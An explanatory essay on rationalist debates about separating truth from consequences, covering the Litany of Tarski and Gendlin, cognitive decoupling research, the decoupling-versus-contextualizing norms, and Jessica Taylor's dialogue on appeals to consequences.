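# Rationalist norms separating truth from consequences: the Litany of Tarski, decoupling and the debate over appeals to consequences

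## Should the consequences of a belief affect whether you hold it?

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making that grew out of essays Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published in the late 2000s. Many of its members call themselves rationalists. From the beginning, they have considered it bad thinking to accept a claim because it would be pleasant if true, or to reject it because it would be awful. They agree much less about how far this prohibition extends. Someone can accept that fear of a diagnosis is no evidence against the diagnosis, and still wonder whether it is always wise to find out, or kind to mention it.

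LessWrong's index page *Appeal to Consequence* defines an appeal to consequences as an argument that someone shouldn't believe or say something because of the effects of doing so, regardless of whether it is true. Such an argument puts epistemic rationality (skill at forming accurate beliefs) in conflict with instrumental rationality (skill at getting what one wants). A person who accepts it may end up believing something false, while a person who rejects it may harm their own interests.

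That definition covers both believing and saying, which causes much of the confusion. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, raises four separate questions: whether it is true, whether a particular smoker should believe it, whether a doctor should say it to that smoker today, and what rule a hospital or forum should have about saying it. The effects of believing the claim have no bearing on its truth, because a person's opinion about smoking doesn't change what smoke does to the lungs. Those effects do bear on the doctor's choice, because speaking is an act and people judge acts partly by their results. Choosing a rule is also an act, though the rule has to serve many speakers at once; Jessica Taylor's 2019 dialogue on appeals to consequences is largely about that choice. Belief is harder to classify because it is both a picture of the world, which can be right or wrong,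 and a state of a person, which can make that person happy or miserable.

Fallacy Files, a website that catalogues errors in reasoning, describes two forms of the fallacy. One infers that P is true because believing it has good consequences, and the other infers that P is false because believing it has bad consequences. Both are invalid because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Believing in Santa Claus may make a child happy and well behaved, but Santa Claus still doesn't exist. The site's discussion of smoking adds that the value of a belief can depend on whether it is true. If cigarettes were harmless, the belief that they cause cancer would frighten people for nothing. Since they do cause cancer, the belief saves lives. Anyone trying to work out the value of such a belief therefore has to determine first whether it is true.

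Two legitimate kinds of argument resemble an appeal to consequences. One judges a plan by the results of carrying it out, which are exactly what matters when assessing a plan. The other tests a claim by its logical consequences. For example, a detective might clear the butler because his guilt would require him to have been in two towns at once. The detective rejects the claim because it implies something impossible, regardless of whether anyone would welcome the implication.

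The site's example of the fallacy is from the creationist Henry Morris, who in 1972 included the "salutary influence" of believing in special creation among seventeen reasons to accept it. A reader named Colin objected that Morris had argued only that people should believe creationism, not that its good effects made it true. The site replied that arguing for belief in a theory ordinarily amounts to arguing for its truth, and that Morris had listed the benefits alongside claims about the age of the earth without distinguishing them. The reply is fair to Morris's list, but Colin's distinction is a real one. "You would be better off believing P" does not commit the fallacy, because it is a claim about what is good for a person, and it may even be correct. Its weakness is that it gives a motive for believing P but no reason to think P is true, and few people can knowingly hold a belief on that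 basis. Rationalists have two short texts for people tempted by such a motive.

### The Litany of Tarski

Yudkowsky gave the first of them in a 2007 essay, *The Meditation on Curiosity*, about people who question their beliefs out of duty. They raise and answer a few objections until they feel they have done enough, then stop with their original beliefs and plans intact. Yudkowsky wanted a way to restore actual curiosity. In his example, a person tensely wondering whether a locked box contains a diamond recites a pair of conditionals instead of dwelling on how wonderful the diamond would be. If the diamond is there, "I desire to believe that the box contains a diamond"; if it is not there, the person desires to believe that it is not. The last line is "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want."

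Much of the litany's effect comes from the instruction that follows it, which is to picture the box with no diamond in it and consider the advantage of believing it empty in that case and the disadvantage of believing otherwise. Someone hoping for a diamond has already imagined finding it many times, so the exercise has them imagine the empty box too.

Any statement can take the diamond's place, as Dixon-Luinenburg, Gyrodiot and Aaron explain in *Litany of Tarski*, LessWrong's entry on the text. People at the community's winter solstice gatherings recite the litany several times in a row, starting with harmless statements such as "The sky is blue" and working up to "I should abandon my plans" and "We are all going to die", according to Secular Solstice's *Litany of Tarski*. In a version about the litany itself, the speaker desires to recite it if reciting helps and not to recite it if it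 doesn't. The same page credits the words to Alfred Tarski with a question mark after his name, but Tarski did not write them.

Tarski was a Polish logician who published a monograph on truth in 1933 and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* recounts, a popular paper on it in 1944. In that paper, *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) takes any sentence p, lets X be a name for that sentence, and writes down this schema:

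X is true if, and only if, p.

Tarski counts a definition of truth as adequate if it implies every equivalence of this form. The standard example, which *Tarski's theory of truth*, a text on the University of Notre Dame's website, quotes from his paper, is that "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. This equivalence doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or wishes. Yudkowsky kept the two-sided structure but replaced "is true" with "I desire to believe". Someone could accept every instance of Tarski's schema and still prefer a pleasant delusion without contradicting themselves, so the desire to believe what is true needs a separate argument.

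Part of Yudkowsky's argument comes from probability theory. In the diamond essay he recommends meditating on a result he had named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|~E) × P(~E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is evidence that may turn up, ~E is its absence, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. Confidence in H after looking for E, averaged over the possible findings, must equal confidence in H before looking. Statisticians call this result the law of total expectation, and LessWrong's reference entry on it also gives that name.

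Suppose a person is 70% sure that a box holds a diamond and is about to shake it. They think there is an 80% chance of hearing a rattle, which would raise their confidence to 80%. Silence must then lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.7. The likely small gain balances the unlikely large loss, so the person cannot expect any test to raise their confidence on average. Yudkowsky's historical example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which a wicked life and a virtuous life were both taken as proof of guilt, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. Under the formula, at most one of the two can be evidence of guilt.

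This means that the person with the box can't count on an honest inquiry to give the answer they hope for. Their hope can only distort the inquiry, by leading them to seek evidence for that answer or to stop early. The formula doesn't explain why anyone should want an honest inquiry. Yudkowsky points to the "advantage" of believing correctly as a reason. He doesn't put figures on that advantage, but they are easy to supply.

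Suppose the locked box costs $400, a diamond is worth $1,000, and the person buys the box if and only if they believe it contains a diamond.

| | Believes there is a diamond, and buys | Believes the box is empty, and does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the box | gain of $600 | $0 |
| No diamond in the box | loss of $400 | $0 |

The true belief is worth more in both rows, by $600 when the diamond is there and by $400 when it is not. The person's belief can determine only the column, because the contents of the box fix the row.

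Now suppose that believing in the diamond is comforting, and that the comfort is worth c dollars. If the box is empty, the false belief yields c − 400 dollars and the true belief yields nothing. A believer whose comfort is worth $100 is therefore still $300 worse off, and the false belief is better only when c is above 400. This threshold doesn't depend on the chance of finding a diamond, because if the diamond is there, the comforting belief is also the true one, and the comfort adds to its advantage.

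So comfort can outweigh accuracy, especially when little money, or little of anything else, depends on the belief. If the box is not for sale and nobody will ever open it, a dollar's worth of comfort is enough. The example makes a strong case for accuracy only when the belief affects a decision. In practice, it is hard to tell when that is. To be sure that an illusion is harmless, a person has to know roughly what the truth is and which later choices it will affect, and that is the knowledge they were trying to avoid.

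### The Litany of Gendlin

The other text is more about dread than hope. *You Can Face Reality* (Yudkowsky, 2007), posted on 9 August 2007, consists entirely of the quotation. Eugene Gendlin, who taught at the University of Chicago and founded a self-help technique called Focusing, wrote the words as prose in his book *Focusing*. Open Library quotes them as a continuous passage from page 138, while a contributor to LessWrong's *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* places them on page 140 of the second edition and confirms that they were not originally a poem.

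The Litany of Gendlin begins with "What is true is already so," meaning that the fact was there before anyone looked. "Owning up to it doesn't make it worse" means that admitting a fact doesn't create it or add to it, and "Not being open about it doesn't make it go away" applies the same thought to hiding it. The next line, "And because it's true, it is what is there to be interacted with," gives a practical reason for looking, since a treatment can only work on the illness the patient actually has. "Anything untrue isn't there to be lived" means that nobody can live in the imagined alternative instead. The last line, "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it," moves from facts to psychology.

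AdeleneDawner, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of a woman who lives in a dangerous neighbourhood and doesn't want to believe it. When she hears gunshots, she tells herself they are cars backfiring. Her risk is the same whatever she tells herself, but if she admits the danger, she can look for somewhere else to live.

AdeleneDawner grants that the admission is less comfortable, and another commenter, christopherj, replies that some people would call that worse. This is the serious objection to the litany. Its defenders in the thread say that "it" refers only to the dreaded fact, so owning up to P does not make P worse. That reading makes the line true but nearly empty because, as a commenter called tog points out, people care whether owning up makes their situation worse, and sometimes it does. The closing line is harder to defend. A man with an undetected and untreatable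 disease is already enduring the disease, but not the dread, which starts when he hears the news. If he would change nothing about his remaining months, he is like someone with a box that is not for sale, and the litany gives him no good reason to ask for the test. Most people would change a great deal on hearing the news, from what they do with their money to whom they visit, and for them the practical line about interacting with what is true applies fully.

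Some commenters went further and suggested that accurate beliefs may be depressing in general, citing a disputed finding that depressed people judge themselves with less bias. Tynam, who has depression, gave what seems the best answer, which is that the condition guards against overoptimistic mistakes but equally against optimistic conclusions that the evidence supports. A mood that lowers every estimate will look accurate wherever most people guess too high, without making anyone better at judging what is true.

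The thread also discussed social consequences. TimFreeman described a circle of friends who all believe X and treat believing it as a badge of membership. Anyone who finds out that X is false and admits it may lose them. Others answered with the case of a gay man who has a homophobic friend. Admitting to himself that he is gay doesn't change whether he is, while telling the friend is an action with consequences, which the litany does not recommend. The distinction between believing and telling is sound, but people find it hard to keep them separate. Freeman doubted that he could lie consistently for long, and Caravelle, who otherwise defended the litany, conceded that a private admission will often force a change in behaviour. Believing something can therefore lead to some of the same social consequences as saying it.

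Gendlin's passage was originally about speech. Cyan, who looked up the context, reported that Gendlin was urging people to tell one another honestly what they feel instead of what the other person would like to hear. "Owning up" and "not being open" referred to whether people did this. Rationalists turned this advice about candour between two people into a rule for how a person should face facts privately.

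### Beliefs that change the facts

Both litanies work best when the belief has no influence on the thing believed. The commenter nshepperd defended Gendlin's second line on this ground, arguing that owning up to P cannot make P worse because a state of mind is not causally connected to P. That is correct for diamonds in boxes but wrong for some other things.

Suppose a nervous speaker has a 50% chance of giving a successful talk if she believes her chance is 50%. If she can work herself up to 90% confidence, her voice steadies and her chance rises to 70%. She is then more likely to succeed, but she is also overconfident by 20 points. Someone following the Litany of Tarski would stay at 50% and give a worse talk, and no reinterpretation of the litany avoids this tradeoff. Whether the overconfidence is worthwhile depends on its other effects, such as whether it leads her to skip the rehearsal.

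In a bank run, depositors' beliefs can make themselves true. If every depositor believes the bank will fail, they all withdraw their money and it fails, but if they all believe it is sound, it survives. Either belief is true once everyone holds it, so both satisfy the litany, and the depositors as a group can't use it to choose between them. They could choose the happier belief for its consequences without any of them believing anything false. A single depositor can't do this, because what the others will do is a fact that her own belief doesn't change.

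### Doing the sum each time

If comfort sometimes outweighs accuracy, and confidence sometimes helps, a person might decide case by case and deceive themselves whenever the benefits exceed the harms. In *Protected From Myself* (October 2008), Yudkowsky rejected the same policy for deceiving others. Acquaintances kept urging him to lie to help his artificial intelligence project, for example by saying that superhuman AI would definitely arrive sooner than he thought, hiding how uncertain he was, or promising Christians that the AI would build their Heaven. They argued that with so much at stake, the small wrong of a lie could not matter, and that anyone who follows expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) ought to tell it.

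He replied that a calculation of expected utility includes only what the calculator already knows to expect, not that lying never has the best result. He had made fundamental mistakes in his early work, and none of his plans had allowed for them. Because he had told his supporters what he really thought, he could list what had changed his mind, and they could decide afresh whether to help him. If he had won them over with claims he never believed, he could not have honestly explained the change. He thought honesty had helped him mainly because it was simpler, since a liar has to remember which story went to whom and invent new ones whenever the plan shifts. He also credited the higher standard he held himself to when he felt an ethical obligation, and suggested that old rules against harming others may keep people from harming themselves.

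This evidence is only Yudkowsky's account of his own career, and he acknowledged that he might be imagining the effect. When a commenter brought up people who hid Jews from the Nazis, he agreed that lying was justified in that case. The essay therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of honesty, with exceptions.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky extended the argument to belief, saying that people should never try to deceive themselves because a clever reason for doing so is more likely to be a mistake than a real benefit. The case may well be stronger here than for lies to others. A liar still knows the truth and can change course when the lie starts to cause harm. Someone who has convinced himself that a box contains a diamond no longer has the information he would need to realize he should stop paying for boxes.

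These are all arguments from consequences. Yudkowsky warns against lying because of what tends to happen to liars, and the instruction attached to the Litany of Tarski is to think about the advantage of believing what is true. He keeps consequences out of the question of whether the box holds a diamond, but uses them to explain why anyone should want to know. A person who values truth for its own sake doesn't need that explanation. Everyone else is relying on the empirical generalisation that accurate beliefs usually benefit the people who hold them, which fails in the case of the nervous speaker.

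## Can a claim be judged apart from its context?

To follow the instruction that comes with the Litany of Tarski, a person has to picture an empty box while still hoping for a diamond, without letting the hope change what they picture. The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls this kind of separation cognitive decoupling and treats it as a mental ability. In 2018 a few bloggers extended the term to a personal style, and then to a rule of conversation that lets a speaker ask others to judge a claim on its own. People now use the word in all three senses, sometimes together. *A High Decoupling Failure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes decoupling and its opposite as "cultural norms, cognitive skills, or personal dispositions".

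The mixture causes trouble because being good at something doesn't entitle anyone to demand it of others. Someone who is excellent at logic puzzles might still owe the other guests an explanation for bringing up murder rates at dinner.

### A banana and two syllogisms

Stanovich took the idea from a 1987 paper in which the psychologist Alan Leslie tried to explain how a small child can pretend that a banana is a telephone. Lucy Keer, who writes the blog Drossbucket, compares Leslie's mechanism to copy and paste. The child sees the banana and forms a mental representation that means "this is a banana". The child's mind then copies the representation, separates the copy from beliefs about the real object, and changes it to "this banana is a telephone". The original doesn't change, so the child can talk into the banana and still know that it is a fruit.

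Stanovich argues that adults do the same whenever they reason about a hypothetical situation. They build a temporary model of the world, try things out in it, and have to keep the model and their real beliefs from mixing. Two syllogisms that Keer takes from Stanovich's work show what happens when they fail to keep them separate.

| | Rose version | Mouse version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All living things need water | All insects need oxygen |
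| Second premise | Roses need water | Mice need oxygen |
| Conclusion | Roses are living things | Mice are insects |

Both have the form "all A are B; C is B; therefore C is A". The form is invalid because B may include things that are not A, as with the mice. Yet most university students judge the rose version valid, while almost nobody accepts the mouse version. They already know that roses are alive, so the conclusion seems to follow from the premises. Their belief about roses is true, but they are mistaken in judging the argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

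Background knowledge can help people reason about a problem as well as mislead them. In another standard puzzle, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". They find this much easier when the rule is that eating tripe makes you sick than when it links numbers to colours.

Keer is not convinced by Leslie's mechanism because it treats beliefs as tidy sentences in the head and doesn't explain how they come to be about real bananas, whereas the context people have to set aside is often a vague mass of associations. She also credits the writer David Chapman with noticing that if toddlers can decouple, the ability can hardly separate rational adults from irrational ones. Stanovich has a partial answer, because he stresses maintaining the separation throughout the reasoning. A child at play has little reason to slip back into treating the banana as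 fruit, while a student looking at the rose syllogism has to keep setting aside a true and familiar belief.

### Cleverness and one's own side

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West measured how this ability varies by giving students syllogisms in which logic and common knowledge conflict. For example, "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, did better. The correlation was 0.47 in an experiment with about 180 students and 0.41 in another with more than 500. Squaring these correlations shows that 22% and 17% of the variation in performance was associated with SAT scores.

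Intelligence gave no such help against myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own opinions or group. In one experiment, some students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. Other students read the same statistic about the car it actually described, the American Ford Explorer, and were told that Germany was considering a ban.

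| Share of students who thought the car | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| should be banned | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| should not be allowed on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Students above the median in intelligence showed this bias just as much as those below it. In other studies, Stanovich and West found a myside bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller in the more able group on any of them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from Stanovich's own research group, calls the bias "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples.

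Stanovich and his colleagues think the instructions explain the difference. Before the syllogisms, the experimenters told students to assume the premises were true and ignore what they knew. Nobody told the students reading about cars to set their loyalties aside. The researchers think more able people are better at decoupling once they know the task calls for it, but no better at noticing when it does. University students vary less in ability than the general public, which can hide a correlation, but the syllogism studies also used students and found a clear one.

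### From an ability to a kind of person

The bloggers wrote about the ability to decouple but mostly left out the findings about bias. Sarah Constantin, summarising Stanovich's research, speculated that there might be a "cognitive decoupling elite" who are good at probabilistic reasoning and score well on tests of bias. Keer used the phrase in Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018). She assumed that such people exist and described what it is like not to be one. She has a doctorate in physics and works as a programmer, but finds reasoning without context "difficult and unpleasant".

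Keer's main illustration is Esther, the narrator of Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*, who loves botany for its leaf shapes and bread mould but can't bear a physics class that reduces everything to letters and numbers. Esther still gets an A in physics, so she can evidently decouple even though she hates it. The style Keer describes therefore differs from the ability Stanovich measured.

Even the style is hard to define. A commenter called nostalgebraist, who likes physics and programming, pointed out that every chess player follows the rules, and that skill lies in choosing among legal moves, which depends on a feel for the position. Mathematicians likewise use pictures and familiar examples to decide which axiom to apply. If so, the people who seem most at home with abstraction also rely on a lot of context. Keer later admitted that she had adopted a term she liked the sound of without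 doing the reading.

### Harris and Klein

John Nerst, a blogger who studies how disagreements go wrong, praised Keer's post in a comment and soon brought the idea to a far larger audience. His 2018 essay *A Deep Dive into the Harris-Klein Controversy* examined a dispute between Sam Harris, an author and podcaster with scientific training, and Ezra Klein, a political journalist. They had argued about Charles Murray's writing on race and IQ in tweets, a dozen emails and a two-hour podcast. Neither took a position on whether genes contribute to group differences, as Quillette's *In-Groups, Out-Groups, and the IDW* (2018) observes, so it was not obvious what they disagreed about.

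In Nerst's reading, as summarised in Quillette, Harris treated the matter as science and Klein treated it as politics. Harris wanted to know whether Murray's claims were within the range of expert opinion, and thought other considerations could wait. Klein thought this left out most of the subject. He replied that nobody could discuss such claims without discussing how people had used them to excuse slavery and discrimination, what policies Murray wanted, and who was speaking. Harris thought this changed the subject.

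Nerst traced the clash to habits of work. Scientists isolate variables, while novelists, journalists and politicians work with associations and allusions. In a passage that Drossbucket quotes, he writes that once a high-decoupler has performed the "magical ritual" of saying "by X I don't mean Y", others must evaluate the claim in isolation. Someone who does not share this custom sees the speaker dismissing a threat to other people and takes it for a lack of empathy. The high-decoupler attributes the other person's refusal to accept the ritual to bias and muddled thinking.

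This account plausibly explains why two intelligent men talked past each other for two hours. But it rests on one quarrel and some generalisations about professions, and it doesn't show that either man was reasoning well. Klein told Harris on the podcast that Harris saw himself in Murray, as another victim of "politically correct mobs", and Harris denied that he was thinking tribally. Quillette cites Stanovich's research because being good at decoupling doesn't protect people from myside bias. Harris's scientific training is therefore no reason to accept his denial, though the research doesn't support Klein's diagnosis either.

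### Leong's two sets of norms

In a May LessWrong post, *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, Chris Leong (2018) applied the idea to the rules of discussion and replaced "low decoupling" with "contextualizing" to avoid a double negative. Under decoupling norms, it is reasonable to require others to consider a claim apart from its context and potential implications, and anyone who keeps raising them looks sloppy or evasive. Under contextualizing norms, it is reasonable to expect the speaker to address some of those implications, and a speaker who refuses looks sloppy or evasive.

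His example was a supposed finding that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else. Under decoupling norms, it would be rude to object to someone stating this plainly. Contextualizing norms would require the speaker at least to add that nobody should treat blue-eyed people as criminals, because the bare statement could stigmatize them.

Leong posted a rewritten version on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. The example group is now people born in even-numbered years, who commit murder at twice the rate of "the general population". Since about half of all people are born in even years, this would mean that people born in odd years never commit murder, so he presumably meant twice the rate of the odd-year group. In a footnote, Leong concedes that the two norms are the ends of a spectrum, which is also how LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Decoupling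 vs Contextualizing*, defines them.

The old definitions obscured the fact that the two norms address different questions. Under the new ones, the decoupling norm begins with a right to have the *truth* of a claim considered on its merits, while the contextualizing norm is about which statements are *acceptable*. A person could grant that right and still hold a speaker to the contextualizing norm, by agreeing that the murder statistic is correct but wishing the speaker had kept quiet. The norms conflict only because Leong's decoupler also claims to owe no attention to worries about the effects of speaking.

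The revised post presents both sides sympathetically. Leong's decoupler says that adults in a free society should be able to state facts directly. On this view, constant disclaimers make frank speech difficult, amount to soft censorship and may lead to the harder kind. They also slow down the inquiry that has raised both living and moral standards. Arguments with several steps also depend on listeners being able to consider a supposition without taking it for the speaker's opinion. If listeners always hear "X would imply Y" as an endorsement of X and Y, nobody can reason aloud about anything unpleasant.

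Rebecca Brown points out in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* that moral philosophers rely on this protection all the time. They can discuss a lottery that kills random people and shares out their organs without anyone supposing that they want one. Brown nevertheless thinks that contextualizing is often the more rational response. She argues first that context can be evidence of how far to trust other evidence. If a trial finds that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, a sensible reader will trust the result less after learning that the manufacturer paid for the trial. By considering who is speaking and what they stand to gain, the reader becomes better informed about the drug.

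Context also determines what a speaker means. When a doctor describes an operation by its chance of success rather than its chance of harm, the patient may reasonably take this as a recommendation. In Brown's example, the remark that there is nothing wrong with women staying at home instead of looking for paid work means something different when it comes from a lifelong campaigner for women's rights than when it comes from a member of the Taliban.

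She applies this to Richard Dawkins, who tweeted in February 2020 that one could deplore eugenics on moral grounds, but it would of course work in practice, as it does for cows, dogs and roses. The journalist Tom Chivers explained the resulting outcry as high decouplers meeting low decouplers. Dawkins had performed the ritual, but many Twitter users ignored it. Brown concludes that such rituals "may only have local power", since people in a seminar accept them but people on a public platform may not. Breeding also "works" only relative to a purpose. Farmers select cows for milk, but Dawkins didn't say what people would be bred for. Readers therefore needed some of the context he wanted to set aside to work out what he was claiming.

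The drug company's money is evidence about whether the result is true, and the Taliban member's identity affects what the sentence means, so none of these examples from Brown is an appeal to consequences. Leong's contextualizer worries instead that bad actors will use a true and clear statement to stir up hatred. A person can accept all of Brown's points about evidence and meaning and still reject that worry as a reason for silence.

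Leong accepts it in part. He thinks it naive to make certain true statements when feelings are running high enough, and naive also to let people who are using true statements as weapons hold their victims to strict decoupling. He is equally wary of those who dismiss every unwelcome claim as part of an agenda. He offers no rule for telling when a situation is too charged, says that it takes wisdom, and asks that society keep at least some spaces for decoupled discussion. (Richard Ngo, writing in 2023, put policy discussions firmly among the contextualizing ones.)

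### Davis's objection: which context?

In *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, Zack Davis (2019) argued that the two norms are a false choice. Everyone thinks context sometimes matters, and no one can address all of it, so people disagree about which parts are relevant.

Davis drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of implicature, which explains how speakers convey more than their sentences literally state. Listeners assume that a speaker is giving as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Suppose a guest asks where the washing machine is, and the host replies that it is by the stairs. The guest then finds the machine broken. The answer was true, but the guest will be baffled if it turns out that the host knew, because the answer implied that the machine worked. The host should have cancelled that implication by mentioning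 the fault, which even the most committed decoupler would want to hear about.

Davis then put Leong's murder statistic into two conversations. In one, Della tells her Aunt Judith that she is excited about a third date with a man who has beautiful blue eyes, and Judith warns her that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the usual rate. Davis guesses that this might raise Della's risk of being murdered from one in a million to one in 500,000. That is an increase of only one in a million, and Della has already learned far more about the man from two dates than she could from his eye colour. Judith is wrong to bring it up, and Davis can explain why without mentioning stigma, because Judith is frightening her niece about something that almost certainly won't happen.

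In the other conversation, a viewer asks a film-maker why so many of the murderers in a prison documentary have blue eyes. The statistic that is useless to Della answers this question. If blue-eyed people were a fifth of the population and killed at twice the rate of everyone else, they would make up a third of the murderers, which is enough for a viewer to notice.

Davis worried that the phrase "contextualizing norms" lends respectability to any demand for a disclaimer. In the comments on *Relevance Norms*, he imagined two political partisans. Geraldine, whose coalition draws on green-eyed people, demands a disclaimer whenever anyone mentions their murder rate. Paulette, whose coalition draws on purple-eyed people, demands one whenever anyone says that purple-eyed people can't hear music. Neither objects to the remark that bothers the other, but both would count as contextualizers, and a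 scale from less context to more could not tell them apart. Davis explained that each finds relevant whatever protects her own side. This is myside bias again, applied to the rules of the conversation. A commenter on *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* similarly argued that contextualizers are not one group, since there are as many kinds of neglected context as there are political aims.

Some readers defended the labels. One replied to Davis that Leong's distinction was meant to help people recognise a common conflict, not to recommend either side. The reader argued that if people approach discussions in these two ways, they need words for it, especially if one way is harmful. The same reader was surprised that Davis, of all people, seemed to object to a concept because of its effects on debate. Davis answered that his complaint was about accuracy. "Contextualizing" covers both pointing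 out that someone has rebutted only the weakest version of an argument, which helps everyone see the truth, and complaining about the side effects of a belief, which doesn't. Using one word for both, he argued, will confuse people who are looking for good norms.

Both are partly right. Leong's labels make it easy to tell a newcomer "We are decoupling here", but they don't help when two people agree that context matters and disagree about whether a particular disclaimer is necessary. Davis allowed that some people may demand more context than others on all topics, whatever their politics, but thought this far from obvious. One could check by counting how often people who ask for disclaimers still do so when the facts are embarrassing for their opponents.

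Davis admitted that his own alternative is incomplete. His essay treats relevance as a "black box" and doesn't explain what makes one fact seem relevant and another not. Linguists have not settled the question either. Schwellenbach's *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* was still reworking Grice's principle of relevance in 2025. Davis's examples do suggest a rough test, that extra information is relevant if it would change what the listener does or answer what the listener asked. The cases of the broken machine and the statistic in the documentary pass this test, but Judith's warning does not.

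The test doesn't address another commenter's objection to Davis, that contextualizers are often worried about consequences rather than implicature. Davis had treated the demand for a disclaimer as a demand to cancel an implication, so that "I am not saying we should stereotype green-eyed people" works the same way as "but it's broken". The commenter replied that a statistic might lead to more stereotyping even if it didn't imply that we should stereotype, because people who already dislike the group will use it against them. A disclaimer can correct a misunderstanding, but these people haven't misunderstood the statistic, and they can leave the disclaimer out when they repeat it.

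## Is the harm of saying something a reason not to say it?

When a disclaimer can't prevent the harm a true statement would do, anyone worried about that harm can only ask the speaker not to say it. Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong, thought this request didn't belong in an argument about whether the statement is true. In July 2019 she expanded a comment she had made while debating the point into *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, and noted that she was exasperated to find it in dispute.

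The thread was about people who become defensive when criticised. Another participant asked whether, under Taylor's norms, a member who saw someone speaking carelessly to a sensitive person could ask for gentler wording. Taylor didn't mind such advice if it came afterwards, or at least didn't derail the discussion, but she objected to people raising it in the middle as though it counted against what the speaker had said.

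### From an easy question to a hard one

In the dialogue, Carter and Quinn are in a town square with a few onlookers, discussing a charity called People Against Drowning Puppies. The charity spent $1.2 million last year and says it saved 2,170 puppies, or one for every $553. Carter has spoken to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn answers that saying this is bad, whether or not it is true.

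Carter calls this an appeal to consequences and therefore a fallacy. Quinn asks why people shouldn't avoid saying things that have bad results. Carter replies that the objection fails as logic, because the harm can't make the figure of 138 false, but concedes that the harm could be a good reason to keep quiet if Quinn could show that it would follow. Quinn then argues that the charity is good and deserves more donations, and that Carter's figure will lead people to give less, so more puppies will drown.

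Carter points out that Quinn counts one effect and ignores others, such as donors learning how charities really work. But Carter has no complete refutation, so Quinn claims to win by default.

By now they are discussing a much harder question. Carter can check records and interview staff to find out how many puppies the charity saved. But to find out whether the world would be better if the onlookers never heard the answer, Carter would have to predict how donors will react, where else their money would go, and what other charities will learn from the episode. Quinn can raise that question in one sentence, but Carter might need weeks to answer it, and in the meantime nobody is looking into the charity.

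### The circle and the regress

Carter takes up the challenge anyway and asks why Quinn thinks the charity is good. Quinn answers that the staff, whom Quinn knows, seem nice and hardworking. Carter replies that they claimed to have saved over 2,000 puppies but saved 138, and Quinn says again that it is bad to say that. Quinn's reasoning is circular because the case for silence assumes that the charity is good, and Quinn then uses that case to dismiss evidence that it isn't.

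Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Quinn was 90% sure the charity was good, and that the former employees would be ten times as likely to say what they did if it were bad. The odds that the charity is good should fall from 9:1 to 9:10, which is a probability of about 47%. The harm Quinn predicts should shrink too, because steering donors away from a bad charity does no damage. But because of the circle, Quinn goes on reasoning from 90%. Carter calls such a belief a "cached fact", a stored conclusion that someone keeps using without rechecking it.

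When Carter says the charity has been dishonest, Quinn objects again, saying that if everyone made such accusations so readily there would be "an all-out rhetorical war". This is another appeal to consequences, made while they are still examining the first. Carter argues that whether publishing the figure is harmful is itself a question of fact, which they can settle only by getting the facts right. If Quinn may stop that inquiry because part of it is harmful, they need another discussion about whether that part is harmful, and Quinn can stop that one too. Carter never gets back to discussing the puppies and ends up swearing at Quinn, who calls this irresponsible.

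This is the best argument in the dialogue because it relies only on what Quinn wants. Someone who cares only about saving puppies from drowning still needs to know how many the charity saves. But the regress doesn't arise unless Quinn keeps objecting. A more reasonable Quinn could raise the worry once, let Carter answer it on the facts and accept the result. One commenter found Quinn's way of arguing so frustrating that they struggled to take anything the character said seriously.

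### A world of well-meant lies

Another argument changes Quinn's mind. Quinn admits to favouring lies with good consequences, and Carter asks what would happen if everyone were equally willing to tell them. History books would be full of convenient stories and schools would teach propaganda. Since people disagree about values and facts, they would lie for different causes. Having learned about the world from these people, Quinn would have little reason to trust any estimate of which lies do good. Even the belief that the puppy charity is effective may be one of their lies.

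Quinn began by asking Carter not to mention a true figure, which isn't the same as lying. Carter's argument still applies, because someone surrounded by people who withhold discouraging figures will also end up misinformed. It is weaker as advice to an individual. A single liar in an honest town can still read accurate newspapers, and giving up lying won't make anyone else's newspaper more accurate. Carter has given a reason for everyone to accept a common rule, and the two go on to discuss such a rule.

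### The rule they settle on

They agree that people may consider consequences when designing general norms, including effects on what everyone will come to know. Carter's example is privacy. A community might forbid discussing people's sex lives without their consent, and a member who sees a breach could then cite the norm without proving that the particular disclosure does harm. Speakers may also weigh consequences privately and decide to say nothing, since nobody has to voice every relevant truth. Otherwise, the norms should protect true speech, and nobody may object to a statement in an argument on the grounds that saying it does harm.

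Carter wants to "outlaw" such objections, and Taylor's opponent in the thread complained that this sounded like a ban on mentioning consequences at all. Taylor explained that she meant "outlaw" in the way that chess outlaws certain moves. If players could remove the other side's king, doing so would always win, so the rules don't count it as a move. Nobody minds, though, if a player lifts the king off the board to demonstrate something. In her view, an appeal to consequences changes the topic, which is fine if everyone consents. A listener may say, "I think saying that is bad, and we could discuss that or carry on," and the speaker may choose to carry on.

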